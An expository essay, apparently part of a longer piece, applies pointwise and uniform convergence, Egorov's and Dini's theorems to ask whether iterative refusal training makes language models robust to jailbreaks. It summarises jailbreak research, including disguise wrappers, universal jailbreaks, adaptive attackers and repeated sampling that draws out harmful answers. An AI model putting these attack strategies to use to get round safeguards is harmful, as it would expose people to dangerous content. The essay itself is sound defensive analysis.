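# Does eventual refusal of every harmful prompt imply worst-case robustness? Pointwise and uniform improvement across model versions

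## Repeated safety training and the claim to be judged

Companies that release large language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help building a bomb, and keep correcting that training after release. When someone finds a prompt (the text a user sends to the model) that still gets a harmful answer, the company can add it to the training data, retrain the model and release a new version. After several rounds, the company has a record of fixes that may look very good.

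A record of fixes may not support a claim about every possible prompt. "For each harmful prompt, there is a version from which the models refuse it" does not imply "there is a version from which the models refuse every harmful prompt." Mathematicians call the first property pointwise convergence and the second uniform convergence. The record may also be too little evidence for even the first, weaker statement.

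### Refusal training and chance

In the simplest form of refusal training, developers pair harmful prompts with polite refusals, mix the pairs into a larger set of ordinary questions and answers, and adjust the model's parameters to make the answers shown more likely. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier experiments, reports that when refusal pairs make up about 5% of the mix, models respond safely to roughly 95% of toxic prompts. Other methods train on written reasoning that justifies the refusal, or on preferences between a better and a worse answer. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared all three methods on three open models. No method produced refusal that was spread over many internal components, left general ability intact and could also be corrected by small, targeted edits.

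A trained model can still answer the same prompt in different ways. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models under 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, and used another model to label each answer as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, the label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the prompts. Labels changed most for requests for copyrighted text, so these figures probably overstate how often a plainly dangerous request gets through.

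Rarer failures take many more tries to show. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested two models on 313 undisguised harmful requests. When the software always picked the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests and Olmo-3-7B to 0.3%. With 10,000 random answers per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose to 74.0% and 17.9% respectively. An automated judge labelled the answers, and with 10,000 answers per request, even a very low error rate can mark many requests as failing. But if the judge errs equally often on both models, an error rate high enough to produce the whole Olmo figure (about 2 in 100,000) would account for only about a quarter of the Llama figure. Most of the Llama failures therefore look real, and a test with one answer per request would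 have missed nearly all of them.

### How a jailbreak enters the next round

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a harmful answer from a model trained to refuse. Typically, as Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) explain in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, it wraps a harmful request in a framing that changes the surface of the prompt but not its intent. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) got harmful help from Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, on 0.3% of direct requests. An attack that used the same short text every time raised the rate to 99.4%.

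An attack like that is a method for turning any number of harmful requests into new prompts. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unblock a whole class. Jailbreaks and prompts are therefore different units of counting, and records of fixes use both.

Once someone has found a jailbreak, the developer can train on it. Han and colleagues take a request that the model already refuses in plain form, pair it with a disguised version, and train the model to treat the disguised version like the plain one. OpenAI, in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), described a full cycle for its browser agent. Prompt injection, in which instructions are hidden in a web page or email that the agent reads, is a different problem from refusal, but the steps carry over. An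 automated attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, searches for attacks that work. OpenAI then trains updated models, prioritizing the attacks that currently succeed, and releases the result to all users.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of such a cycle in production. The system it describes maintains a guardrail for the Chinese company Sangfor. The guardrail is a small separate model that screens the main model's inputs and outputs. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples of it. Language models expand these into about 4,000 training samples, half harmful and half harmless. The system then checks the samples, retrains the guardrail and redeploys it. Each adaptation takes 16 to 24 hours. In two months the system closed 14 of 15 new threat scenarios without further human help.

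Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises that the cycle will end in perfect robustness. OpenAI considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. Earlier in June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that somebody would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually. A reader of the record may be tempted to infer the stronger claim of eventual perfect robustness.

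### Notation

A safety training round is one cycle of finding prompts that get harmful answers, training the model to refuse them, and releasing a new version. Version n is the model after n rounds. A harmful prompt is one the model must refuse under the developer's policy, and X is the set of all harmful prompts, including those nobody has written yet. When an attacker invents a new jailbreak, the known part of X grows, but X stays the same.

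The failure probability $f_n(x)$ is the probability that version n gives a harmful answer to prompt x, with temperature and similar settings held fixed. Angell and colleagues estimate this quantity for single models and call it "query-risk".

The tolerance ε is the failure probability below which a prompt counts as refused. At ε = 0.001, a prompt that fails just under 0.1% of the time counts as refused, yet someone who sends it 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Both definitions of convergence below therefore require success at every tolerance, however small.

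The rounds needed for a prompt, N(x), is the first version from which the prompt is refused and stays refused:

$$N(x) = \min\{\,m : f_n(x) < \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } n \ge m\,\}$$

If no such version ever comes, N(x) is infinite. A stricter tolerance can only leave N(x) unchanged or raise it.

Finally, the worst-case failure of version n is

$$w_n = \sup_{x \in X} f_n(x)$$

The supremum is the smallest number that no $f_n(x)$ exceeds. Worst-case robustness means that $w_n$ is small. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar-sounding quantity, "worst-query risk", which is the highest failure probability among some number of prompts drawn from a given source, up to 90,000 in the paper's tests. This risk can never exceed $w_n$, and it may be far lower if the source rarely or never yields the prompts that cause failure.

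### The two claims

Pointwise convergence means that for every tolerance and every harmful prompt there is a round from which the models refuse that prompt. With ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is":

$$\forall \varepsilon > 0 \;\; \forall x \in X \;\; \exists N \;\; \forall n \ge N : \; f_n(x) < \varepsilon$$

Uniform convergence means that for every tolerance there is one round from which the models refuse all harmful prompts:

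$$\forall \varepsilon > 0 \;\; \exists N \;\; \forall x \in X \;\; \forall n \ge N : \; f_n(x) < \varepsilon$$

The two lines differ only in the order of "∀x" and "∃N", which can be read as an order of moves. Under pointwise convergence, the attacker names a prompt first, and the developer answers with a number of rounds that suffices for that prompt. Under uniform convergence, the developer must commit to a number of rounds first, and the attacker then searches all of X for a prompt that still works. Uniform convergence is equivalent to $w_n$ tending to 0.

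Good mathematicians have missed the difference between pointwise and uniform convergence. Augustin-Louis Cauchy argued in 1821 that the sum of any convergent infinite series of continuous functions must be continuous. Niels Henrik Abel offered counterexamples in 1826. The theorem is true if the series converges uniformly, but pointwise convergence is not enough.

### An invented record

Suppose a developer keeps a list of 1,000 known harmful prompts and tries the whole list on each new version, with these results:

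| Version | Prompts refused | Prompts still answered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 |
| 2 | 900 | 100 |
| 3 | 970 | 30 |
| 4 | 995 | 5 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 0 |

The developer sums this up as "we fix whatever is found". What can we conclude from this about how version 5 responds to prompt 1,001, a harmful prompt not on the list?

The table doesn't establish that even the 1,000 listed prompts will stay refused, which is what N(x) requires. Version 4 still answered five of them, so the current run of refusals for those five is only one version long. The totals could also hide regressions, where a later version answers a prompt that an earlier one refused, because the 970 prompts refused by one version need not all be among the 995 refused by a later one. Each test result is also a single random draw, so a refusal could be due to chance. But suppose that N(x) is at most 5 for every prompt on the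 list. Getting from the table to a useful claim about the worst case still takes three more steps.

### From known prompts to all prompts

The training cycle acts only on prompts that somebody has found. If nobody ever finds prompt 1,001, the procedure does not require any version to refuse it, and N(1,001) may be infinite. All five versions could fail on that prompt with probability 0.9 without contradicting the table. So the record does not establish pointwise convergence, let alone uniform convergence.

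Training on some prompts also changes the answers to others; otherwise, a 5% share of refusal pairs could not achieve much. Training on the listed prompts may well have fixed prompt 1,001 too. There is a fair chance of this if prompt 1,001 resembles them, but it is less likely if an attacker wrote the prompt after studying version 5, because the attacker will have tried to avoid that resemblance.

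Test results for Anthropic's models resemble the table. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports tests by the security company 0DIN in which the number of working jailbreaks fell from 130 on Claude Opus 4.7 to 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The 11 were already known before Fable 5's release, and Hall calls the number a minimum because the suspension of access cut the testing short. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports 620 harmful answers from Fable 5, confirmed by a panel of five judge models, in response to automated attackers that mostly wrote new prompts. The later Fable 5.1 did worse on the attacks run against both models. Harmful answers and jailbreaks are different units, so 620 does not contradict 11. Still, the small number of old jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 was a poor guide to how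 many harmful answers a new search would find.

"Whatever is found" also assumes that the developer acts on every finding. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's predecessor worked unchanged on the new model.

### From all prompts eventually to all prompts by one round

Now suppose the search is thorough enough that every prompt in X eventually gets fixed. Then every N(x) is finite and pointwise convergence holds, but the numbers N(x) may have no upper bound. In that case, every version leaves some prompts unfixed, and an attacker needs only one of them. Simple counterexamples prove that $w_n$ can stay at 1 forever while $f_n(x)$ goes to 0 for each x.

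We cannot tell from the table whether this is happening. Any finite list on which every N(x) is finite has a largest N(x), here 5, so the pointwise and uniform claims are both true on the list. The pointwise claim can be true while the uniform claim is false only when prompts outside the list are included. Lengthening the list to 10,000 or a million prompts does not change that, although it may well improve the model.

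### From a round that exists to one that is known and affordable

Suppose uniform convergence holds, so that for ε = 0.001 some number of rounds is enough for every harmful prompt. The definition gives no way to calculate that number. If version 5 refuses every known harmful prompt, the number could still be 5 or 5 million, so the developer cannot justifiably say that the safety training is finished.

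The developer must also be able to reach that number of rounds with a model people still want to use. A model that refuses everything has $w_n = 0$ from the first round, and real fixes can move partway toward that. After the Amazon report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier (a separate screening model rather than a change to refusal training) that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The rounds could also take too long. Sangfor's automated system is fast, and it needs 16 to 24 hours for one adaptation. If each round took that long and the uniform bound were 10,000 rounds, running them back to back would take between 18 and 27 years.

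## Why eventual refusal of each prompt does not bound the number of rounds

In each of the three examples below, the developer eventually fixes every harmful prompt, but the worst case never improves. Although the models are imaginary and far simpler than real ones, one possible case is enough to refute the inference from pointwise to uniform convergence.

### Growing disguise

Suppose an attacker can wrap a harmful request in one layer of disguise, or two, or any number. Number the prompts by depth of disguise, x = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Version n refuses every prompt up to depth n and answers every deeper one:

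$$f_n(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \le n \\ 1 & \text{if } x > n \end{cases}$$

The prompt at depth 7 works on versions 1 to 6, and every version from 7 onward refuses it, so N(7) = 7. In general, N(x) = x. Every N(x) is finite, so pointwise convergence holds, and there are no regressions. But version n answers the prompt at depth n + 1, so $w_n = 1$ for every n and the worst case never improves.

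Each round in this example permanently fixes a new depth. The only problem is that the disguises have no maximum depth. Real models accept prompts up to some maximum length, so a real list of disguises would end somewhere. If it ended at depth one million, $w_n$ would be 1 up to version 999,999 and 0 from version 1,000,000 on. Uniform convergence would then hold, but it would not help anyone relying on the first few hundred versions.

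### The moving hole

Now suppose version n answers prompt n and refuses all the others. Prompt 7 works only on version 7, so N(7) = 8, and in general N(x) = x + 1. Pointwise convergence therefore holds again. Each version has only one flaw, while each version in the first example has infinitely many, but $w_n$ is still 1 for every n because the worst case is 1 whenever at least one prompt works.

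The moving hole does involve regressions. For example, versions 1 to 6 refuse prompt 7, but version 7 answers it. A developer who retests only the attacks that worked on earlier versions will never notice, because every version refuses all of those attacks. When version 7 comes out, they are prompts 1 to 6, and version 7 refuses each one.

One might hope that this could not happen if similar prompts had similar failure probabilities. Heil (2011), in *Egoroff’s Theorem*, gives a counterexample. Treat prompts as points between 0 and 1, and let $f_n$ be a spike that climbs in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/(2n), then falls back to 0 at x = 1/n. Within any one version, prompts that are close enough together fail about equally often. The prompt at x = 0.01 fails 2% of the time on version 1, every time on version 50, and never from version 100 on. The spike moves towards 0 and gets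 narrower, but it never gets lower. (Dini's theorem excludes this behaviour if, among other conditions, no prompt's failure probability ever rises.)

### Slower and slower fixes

In the third example every prompt improves in every round. Label each prompt by its failure probability on version 1, a number x that is at least 0 and less than 1, and suppose that each further round multiplies the failure probability by x again. Then

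$$f_n(x) = x^n$$

A prompt with x = 0.9 fails 90% of the time on version 1, 81% on version 2 and about 73% on version 3. For a tolerance of ε = 0.01, the number of rounds needed is the smallest n with $x^n < 0.01$, which is the first whole number above ln(0.01)/ln(x).

| x | Share of the remaining failure probability removed per round | N(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10% | 44 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 459 |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 4,603 |

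For x close to 1, N(x) is about 4.6/(1 − x), so a prompt ten times closer to 1 needs about ten times as many rounds. Tightening the tolerance a hundredfold, to 0.0001, only doubles the number of rounds for each prompt, to within one round.

In this example, no prompt ever gets worse, and the failure probability of every prompt that can fail shrinks by a constant percentage each round. But the percentage differs between prompts and has no positive minimum. On version 1,000, the prompt with x ≈ 0.9993 still fails half the time. On every version, the failure probability approaches 1 as x approaches 1, so $w_n = 1$ for every n here too, although no single prompt fails with certainty. The argument only needs prompts with x as close to 1 as one likes, not a prompt at every point between 0 and 1.

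### The order of play

The attacker beats every version in these examples by choosing the prompt after seeing the version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Independence Friendly Logic* (2009) explains how logicians read a sentence as a game in which player 1 makes a choice at each "for every" and player 2 makes a choice at each "there is", so the order of these phrases gives the order of moves. The sentence is true if player 2 has a winning strategy, which is a way of choosing that wins whatever player 1 does.

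Under pointwise convergence, the attacker names the prompt x first, so the developer can always win the growing-disguise game by replying N = x. The developer's winning strategy is a function N(x), which may give a different answer for each prompt.

Under uniform convergence, the developer must commit to N before the attacker chooses a prompt, so the attacker can always win in these examples. Against version N, the attacker sends the prompt at depth N + 1 in the first example and prompt N in the second. In the third, the attacker sends the prompt with $x = 0.99^{1/N}$, on which version N fails 99% of the time.

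A released model is in the second game, because the developer finishes training it before the attacker types anything. Researchers who study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err, have long treated the order of moves as decisive. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) calls the defender's task easy if the attacker goes first, since the defender can train on the attacks. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) likewise says the defender has a significant advantage in that case. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that the worst-case robustness of language models has to be measured against the strongest possible attacker, one who adapts to the defence.

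An attacker can adapt prompts to a particular version without seeing its internals. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes attacks in which a second language model writes a prompt, reads the reply and revises the prompt. This requires only the ability to send prompts and read answers. A fixed test set does not change in response to the defence.

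Safety training is a repeated game in which the developer moves again after each successful attack, so its record is easy to misread. Suppose the attacks use growing disguise. Depth 2 breaks version 1 and version 2 fixes it, then depth 3 breaks version 2 and version 3 fixes it. After 100 such exchanges, the log contains 100 attacks and 100 lasting fixes, a success rate of 100%. But this rate only measures how well the developer fixes known prompts, which is easier than withstanding a prompt chosen after the version is trained. An attacker facing version 101 still succeeds with depth 102.

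### What an average failure rate leaves out

Developers often report the share of test prompts that get a harmful answer, which is an average. To compute one for the first two examples, we need to know how common each prompt is. Suppose that a harmful prompt drawn at random is prompt k with probability $2^{-k}$, so that half of them are prompt 1, a quarter are prompt 2, and so on. With growing disguise, version n fails on everything deeper than n, and the average failure rate is

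$$A_n = \sum_{k=n+1}^{\infty} 2^{-k} = 2^{-n}$$

With the moving hole, version n fails only on prompt n, which also has probability $2^{-n}$. The figures are therefore the same for both examples:

| Version | Average failure rate | Expected harmful answers per million prompts | Chance that a test of 1,000 random prompts finds no failure | Worst-case failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 500,000 | under 0.1% | 1 |
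| 5 | 3.1% | 31,250 | under 0.1% | 1 |
| 10 | 0.098% | 977 | 38% | 1 |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1 | 99.9% | 1 |

The average failure rate declines more slowly in the third example. If x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average for version n is 1/(n + 1), which is 9% at version 10 and reaches 0.1% at version 999.

The third column of the table gives the expected number of failures, which *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates as the number of queries times the average failure probability. If people send a million harmful prompts a day in these proportions, the expected number of harmful answers falls from 500,000 a day to about one. But someone who knows which prompt version 20 still answers needs only one try to get a harmful answer.

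An average does give some information about individual prompts. If p(x) is the share of prompts that are x, then x alone contributes p(x)·f_n(x) to the average, and so

$$f_n(x) \le \frac{A_n}{p(x)}$$

If the average failure rate is 0.1%, a prompt that makes up 1% of the total can fail at most 10% of the time, because otherwise it alone would push the average above 0.1%. A prompt that makes up less than 0.1% of the total can fail every time without doing so. A newly invented prompt is likely to be this rare.

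By the same inequality, if the average tends to 0, then so does $f_n(x)$ for every prompt with a positive share, which is pointwise convergence. The converse follows from the dominated convergence theorem, which says that if functions with values between 0 and 1 converge pointwise, their averages converge too. *Metastable convergence theorems* (Avigad, Dean and Rute, 2011) starts from this theorem. So if the proportions stay fixed and every prompt has a positive share, the average tends to 0 exactly when $f_n(x)$ tends to 0 for every prompt. However low the average goes, it can support only pointwise convergence, which is weaker than uniform convergence.

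A real model can respond very differently to prompts that look almost the same. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, with no attempt to disguise them, and estimated the failure probability of every wording. For the two requests they print, chosen at random, the original wordings each had a failure probability of about one in seven million on Llama-3.1-8B. The worst of the 25 rewordings had a failure probability of 0.14% for one request and 28% for the other. Picking the worst of 25 after seeing the results is a very weak form of moving second, and for one request it raised the failure probability by a factor of about two million.

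### Egorov's theorem

Carlo Severini in 1910 and Dmitri Egorov in 1911 published independent proofs of a theorem that derives something close to uniform convergence from pointwise convergence. The theorem uses a measure, which is a rule that assigns sizes to sets. Here the size of a set of prompts can be the probability that a harmful prompt from an ordinary user belongs to it, so all of X has size 1.

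Suppose X has finite total size and $f_n(x)$ tends to 0 for every x, except perhaps on a set of size 0. Then, by Egorov's theorem, for every δ > 0 there is a set E of size less than δ such that $f_n$ tends to 0 uniformly outside E. The functions must also be measurable, which is automatic if X is a list of prompts, each with its own probability. *Littlewood's three principles* reproduces J. E. Littlewood's informal version from 1944, that every convergent sequence of measurable functions is "nearly uniformly convergent".

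Heil's proof can be stated in terms of the rounds each prompt needs. For a fixed tolerance, the set of prompts that need more than k rounds, those with N(x) > k, can only shrink as k grows. No prompt stays in the set forever, because every N(x) is finite. Since the whole space has finite size, the size of this set tends to 0. So for some k, the prompts that need more than k rounds have total size less than δ/2. For the next, stricter tolerance, we choose a k that leaves out less than δ/4, then δ/8, and so on through a sequence of tolerances that tends to 0. The set E consists of all prompts left out at any stage, so its size is less than δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which is δ.

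We can specify E in all three examples. For δ = 0.1%, with growing disguise and the probabilities above, E can be all prompts deeper than 10. Their total probability is $2^{-10}$, or 0.098%, and the models refuse everything else from version 10 on. The same E works for the moving hole from version 11 on. In the third example, with x spread evenly, E can be the prompts with x above 0.999. For all other prompts, 4,603 rounds are enough at a tolerance of 0.01. If E is instead the prompts with x above 0.99, a set ten times as large, 459 rounds are enough.

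### Why the small set protects users but not against attackers

This guarantee is useful for ordinary users, who send prompts in the usual proportions and so will rarely hit E. The developer can make E rarer still by doing more rounds. Statistical forecasts of rare failures also rely on the proportions of prompts staying about the same. Jones and colleagues tested 900 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 90,000 from the same source, and 86% of these forecasts for harmful requests were within a factor of ten. The paper notes that real adversaries may adapt their queries to the model, and it leaves open how accurate the forecasts would be in that case.

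Egorov's theorem assumes one fixed measure for all versions, but an attacker doesn't draw prompts from it. With growing disguise, an attacker sends version 10 only prompts of depth 11, and version 11 only prompts of depth 12. These prompts all fall in E, however rarely ordinary users send prompts from it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* makes the same point about attacks computed from the defender's own model, which have no "well-defined static distribution" for the defender to detect. E may also be easy to search despite its small measure, because an attacker may need only a simple rule, such as "add another layer", to reach it.

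The developer could choose a measure that treats all prompts alike by giving each one size 1, but if there are infinitely many prompts, the total size is infinite and the theorem no longer applies. The moving hole is then a counterexample. The only set of size less than 1 is the empty set, so uniform convergence outside a sufficiently small set would mean uniform convergence everywhere, which does not hold for the moving hole.

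Even for ordinary users, the theorem guarantees that some number of rounds is enough but gives no way to find that number. Avigad and colleagues point out that one cannot in general compute how fast a sequence converges from the sequence itself, because it may begin with a long run of zeros and then rise without warning. In the moving hole example, the first 999 versions all refuse prompt 1,000, but version 1,000 does not.

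Developers can calculate a bound on how long they must wait for a temporary plateau. If the average failure rate never rises from one version to the next, it can fall by a full percentage point in at most 100 non-overlapping stretches of ten rounds, because it cannot fall by more than 100 points in total. Among any 101 consecutive stretches, there must be at least one in which the rate falls by less than one point. A developer who trains for long enough will therefore eventually see a plateau, whether or not the rate is close to its final value.

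## Conditions that would make the inference valid

Pointwise convergence implies uniform convergence if the set of prompts is finite, if the conditions of Dini's theorem (1878) hold, or if there is a fixed limit on how much the failure probability can differ between similar prompts. These assumptions vary in how well they fit real models and in how many rounds or tests they would require.

### A finite set of prompts

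If X is finite and every N(x) is finite, one of the numbers N(x) is the largest:

$$N^* = \max_{x \in X} N(x)$$

Let N* be the largest N(x). Every version from N* on has reached N(x) for every prompt, so it refuses all of them. The proof allows any number of regressions before version N* and doesn't require similar prompts to behave similarly. It fails for an infinite set because there may be no largest N(x), as with growing disguise.

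Every real model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once, so only finitely many prompts fit. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^100 prompts of up to 20 tokens and about 10^5,000,000 of up to a million tokens. Because the number of prompts is finite for any fixed context window, pointwise convergence implies uniform convergence, and some number of rounds is enough for every prompt.

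The developer cannot reach that number by fixing prompts one at a time. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, points out that no organisation could go through all the strings that fit in a modern context window. A developer fixing a billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have fixed about 4 × 10^26 by now.

The task is unmanageable even though most strings are gibberish and many of the rest are harmless. Vassilev notes that adding harmless text to a harmful prompt can produce a longer prompt that is still harmful. Suppose we put 1,000 harmless sentences in front of one harmful request and choose each sentence from two possible wordings. This gives 2^1,000, or about 10^301, different prompts, all of which fit easily in a window of a million tokens.

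If every round fixes at least one more prompt and no prompt regresses, the number of rounds is at most the number of prompts in X. Without these assumptions, N* can be arbitrarily large even if X contains a single prompt. The argument also needs one maximum prompt length for all versions. If the developer keeps enlarging the context window, the set of possible prompts keeps growing, and there may again be no largest N(x).

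In practice, a round that fixes one prompt usually fixes others too. If harmful prompts fell into 500 groups and each round permanently fixed a whole new group, 500 rounds would be enough, however many prompts each group contained. But the finite-set argument gives no reason to expect a fix to carry over to other prompts, because it uses no relationship between them. Dini's theorem and the Lipschitz argument both assume some notion of nearness between prompts.

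### Dini's theorem

By Dini's theorem, $w_n$ tends to 0 if four conditions hold:

- X is compact, a property explained below.
- Each $f_n$ is continuous, so prompts that are close enough together have almost the same failure probability on version n.
- There are no regressions of any size: $f_{n+1}(x) \le f_n(x)$ for every prompt and every version.
- $f_n(x)$ tends to 0 for every prompt.

A set is closed if it contains every point that its members approach. A space with a notion of distance is compact if every sequence of nonempty closed sets, each inside the one before, has at least one point that belongs to all of them. In ordinary d-dimensional space, the compact sets are those that are closed and bounded.

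For the proof, fix a tolerance ε and let $K_n$ be the set of prompts that still work too often on version n:

$$K_n = \{\,x \in X : f_n(x) \ge \varepsilon\,\}$$

Each $K_n$ is closed because $f_n$ is continuous: if version n fails with probability at least ε on a sequence of prompts approaching x, then it also fails with probability at least ε on x. Each $K_{n+1}$ lies inside $K_n$ because there are no regressions. Suppose that no $K_n$ is empty. By compactness, some prompt x belongs to all of them, so $f_n(x) \ge \varepsilon$ for every n. But $f_n(x)$ tends to 0, which is a contradiction. So some $K_N$ is empty, and from version N on, the models fail with probability less than ε on every prompt.

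Feldman (2016) proves the same result in *Dini's Theorem*, using the sets of prompts that each version refuses. These sets grow from version to version and together cover X. If X is compact, finitely many of them cover it, so the largest of those is all of X.

Under these conditions, if an attacker can find a working prompt for each version, then some single prompt works on every version.

### What happens without each condition

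The example of slower and slower fixes, $f_n(x) = x^n$ for 0 ≤ x < 1, satisfies every condition except compactness. Prompts take longer to fix the closer they are to x = 1, which isn't in the set. Adding it makes the set compact, but $f_n(1) = 1$ for every n, so the developer never fixes that prompt. A compact set includes such limiting cases, so they have to improve along with all the other prompts.

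To see why continuity matters, let x range from 0 to 1 with both ends included, and let

$$f_n(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 0 < x < 1/n \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The prompt at x = 0.01 works on versions 1 to 99 and on no later version. No version answers a prompt that an earlier version refused, every N(x) is finite, and the set of prompts is compact. Yet $w_n = 1$ for every n, because each version answers all the prompts just above 0. Every version refuses the prompt at 0 itself, so the failure probability jumps from 0 at that prompt to 1 just above it.

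Heil's travelling spike, a continuous form of the moving hole, satisfies every condition except the one on regressions, which rules out even small ones. If a single prompt's failure probability rises from 0.1% to 0.2% between two versions, the theorem no longer applies, even if the probability stays below the tolerance throughout.

The limit must also be zero everywhere. *Counterexamples for Dini's Theorem* (2025), a teaching note from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, includes a function that falls in a straight line from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1/(2n) and stays at 0 from there on. If this function gives the probability that version n fails on prompt x, the developer eventually fixes every prompt except the one at x = 0. Excluding that prompt doesn't make convergence uniform on the rest, because on every version, prompts close enough to 0 still fail with a probability as close to 1 as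 we like.

### Applying Dini's theorem to text

Text has no built-in notion of nearness. If we treat strings as separate items, every set of strings is closed and every function on them is continuous, so the continuity condition always holds. But only finite sets are then compact. If we list the members of an infinite set of prompts and remove the first one, then the first two, and so on, the remaining sets are closed, nonempty and nested, but no prompt belongs to all of them, which is impossible in a compact set. Dini's theorem therefore covers only finite sets of plain strings, where the largest N(x) already gives a bound without any condition on regressions.

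An infinite set of strings can be compact under a suitable notion of nearness. In *Classifying Dini's Theorem*, Berger and Schuster (2006) treat two infinite sequences of 0s and 1s as close if they agree for a long way from the start. The same definition works for sequences of tokens. Any version that reads only a fixed number of tokens is then continuous, and later versions may read more. However, the developer must also fix failures on infinitely long prompts, for which no test record can exist.

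A more natural choice for language models is the space of embeddings, the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent tokens inside a model. A prompt of 20 tokens becomes 20 vectors, which together form one point in a space with many dimensions. We can enclose all prompts of that length in a closed, bounded region, which is compact. But most points in the region lie between tokens and correspond to no text, and the other three conditions must hold at those points too. If they do, the conclusion also covers attackers who run a model on their own computers and feed it vectors directly. Retraining can move the vectors, so the developer would need to choose one space for describing all versions.

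Continuity may also fail here. When a conventional transformer samples its tokens at a fixed temperature above zero, $f_n$ is continuous because it is a sum of products of token probabilities, which vary continuously with the vectors. If the software always picks the most probable token, $f_n$ can jump from 0 to 1 where two tokens tie.

Mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large models, have another source of jumps. For each token, the model scores its subnetworks, called experts, and activates only the few with the highest scores. When two experts tie for the last active place, a tiny change in the input can replace one with the other and change the output abruptly. Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* that these ties have zero volume in the input space, but that an input drifting at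 random will almost surely reach one. They also propose gradually blending in experts that are close to a tie, which makes the model's output continuous.

Even if all four conditions hold, Dini's theorem, like Egorov's, guarantees that some number of rounds N is enough without giving N. A better proof cannot supply it either. *Dini's Theorem* (Bridges, 2001) explains that the classical statement cannot be proved constructively, which would require a method for finding N.

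### A shared Lipschitz constant

A function is Lipschitz with constant L if its values at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between the points. Suppose that one constant works for all versions:

$$|f_n(x) - f_n(y)| \le L\,\|x-y\| \quad \text{for all } n, x, y$$

With L = 1, for example, the failure probabilities of two prompts 0.05 apart differ by at most 5 percentage points in every model version.

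Now choose finitely many test points, called centres, so that every prompt lies within ε/(2L) of at least one of them. If version n has a failure probability below ε/2 at every centre, then for any prompt x and its nearest centre c,

$$f_n(x) \le f_n(c) + L\,\|x-c\| < \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + L \cdot \frac{\varepsilon}{2L} = \varepsilon$$

So a finite test set can certify that every prompt, including those nobody has tried, has a failure probability below the tolerance. If the 1,000 prompts in the invented record formed such a set of centres, and each had a failure probability below ε/2 on version 5, then prompt 1,001 would have to lie near one of them, and the developer could be sure that version 5 refuses it, regardless of how earlier versions behaved.

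Pointwise convergence also becomes uniform. Because there are only finitely many centres, the finite-set argument applies to them at tolerance ε/2, and the largest N(c) among them is then enough for every prompt. Unlike Dini's theorem, this argument still works if a later version does worse than an earlier one on some prompts.

All versions must share the same Lipschitz constant L. Heil's spike rises from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1/(2n), so version n needs L = 2n, and no single L works for every version. Equicontinuity, a weaker assumption, is still enough for uniform convergence on a closed, bounded interval. It requires that for any chosen precision there is one distance, the same for all versions, such that prompts within that distance of each other have failure probabilities that agree to that precision. *Generalizations of Dini's Theorem under Weakened Monotonicity Conditions* (Khatiwada,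 2025) proves that equicontinuity can replace Dini's condition on regressions. With a known Lipschitz constant, however, the developer can also calculate how closely to space the tests.

### The size of the grid

To count the centres, suppose the prompts fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and let the distance between two points be their largest difference in any one coordinate. With L = 1 and ε = 0.1, each centre covers the points within 0.05 of it, which form a cube with sides of length 0.1. Ten of these fit along each side of the large cube, so the grid needs 10^d centres. With ε = 0.01, it needs 100^d.

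| Dimensions | Centres for ε = 0.1 | Centres for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| 100 | 10^100 | 10^200 |
| 15,360 | 10^15,360 | 10^30,720 |

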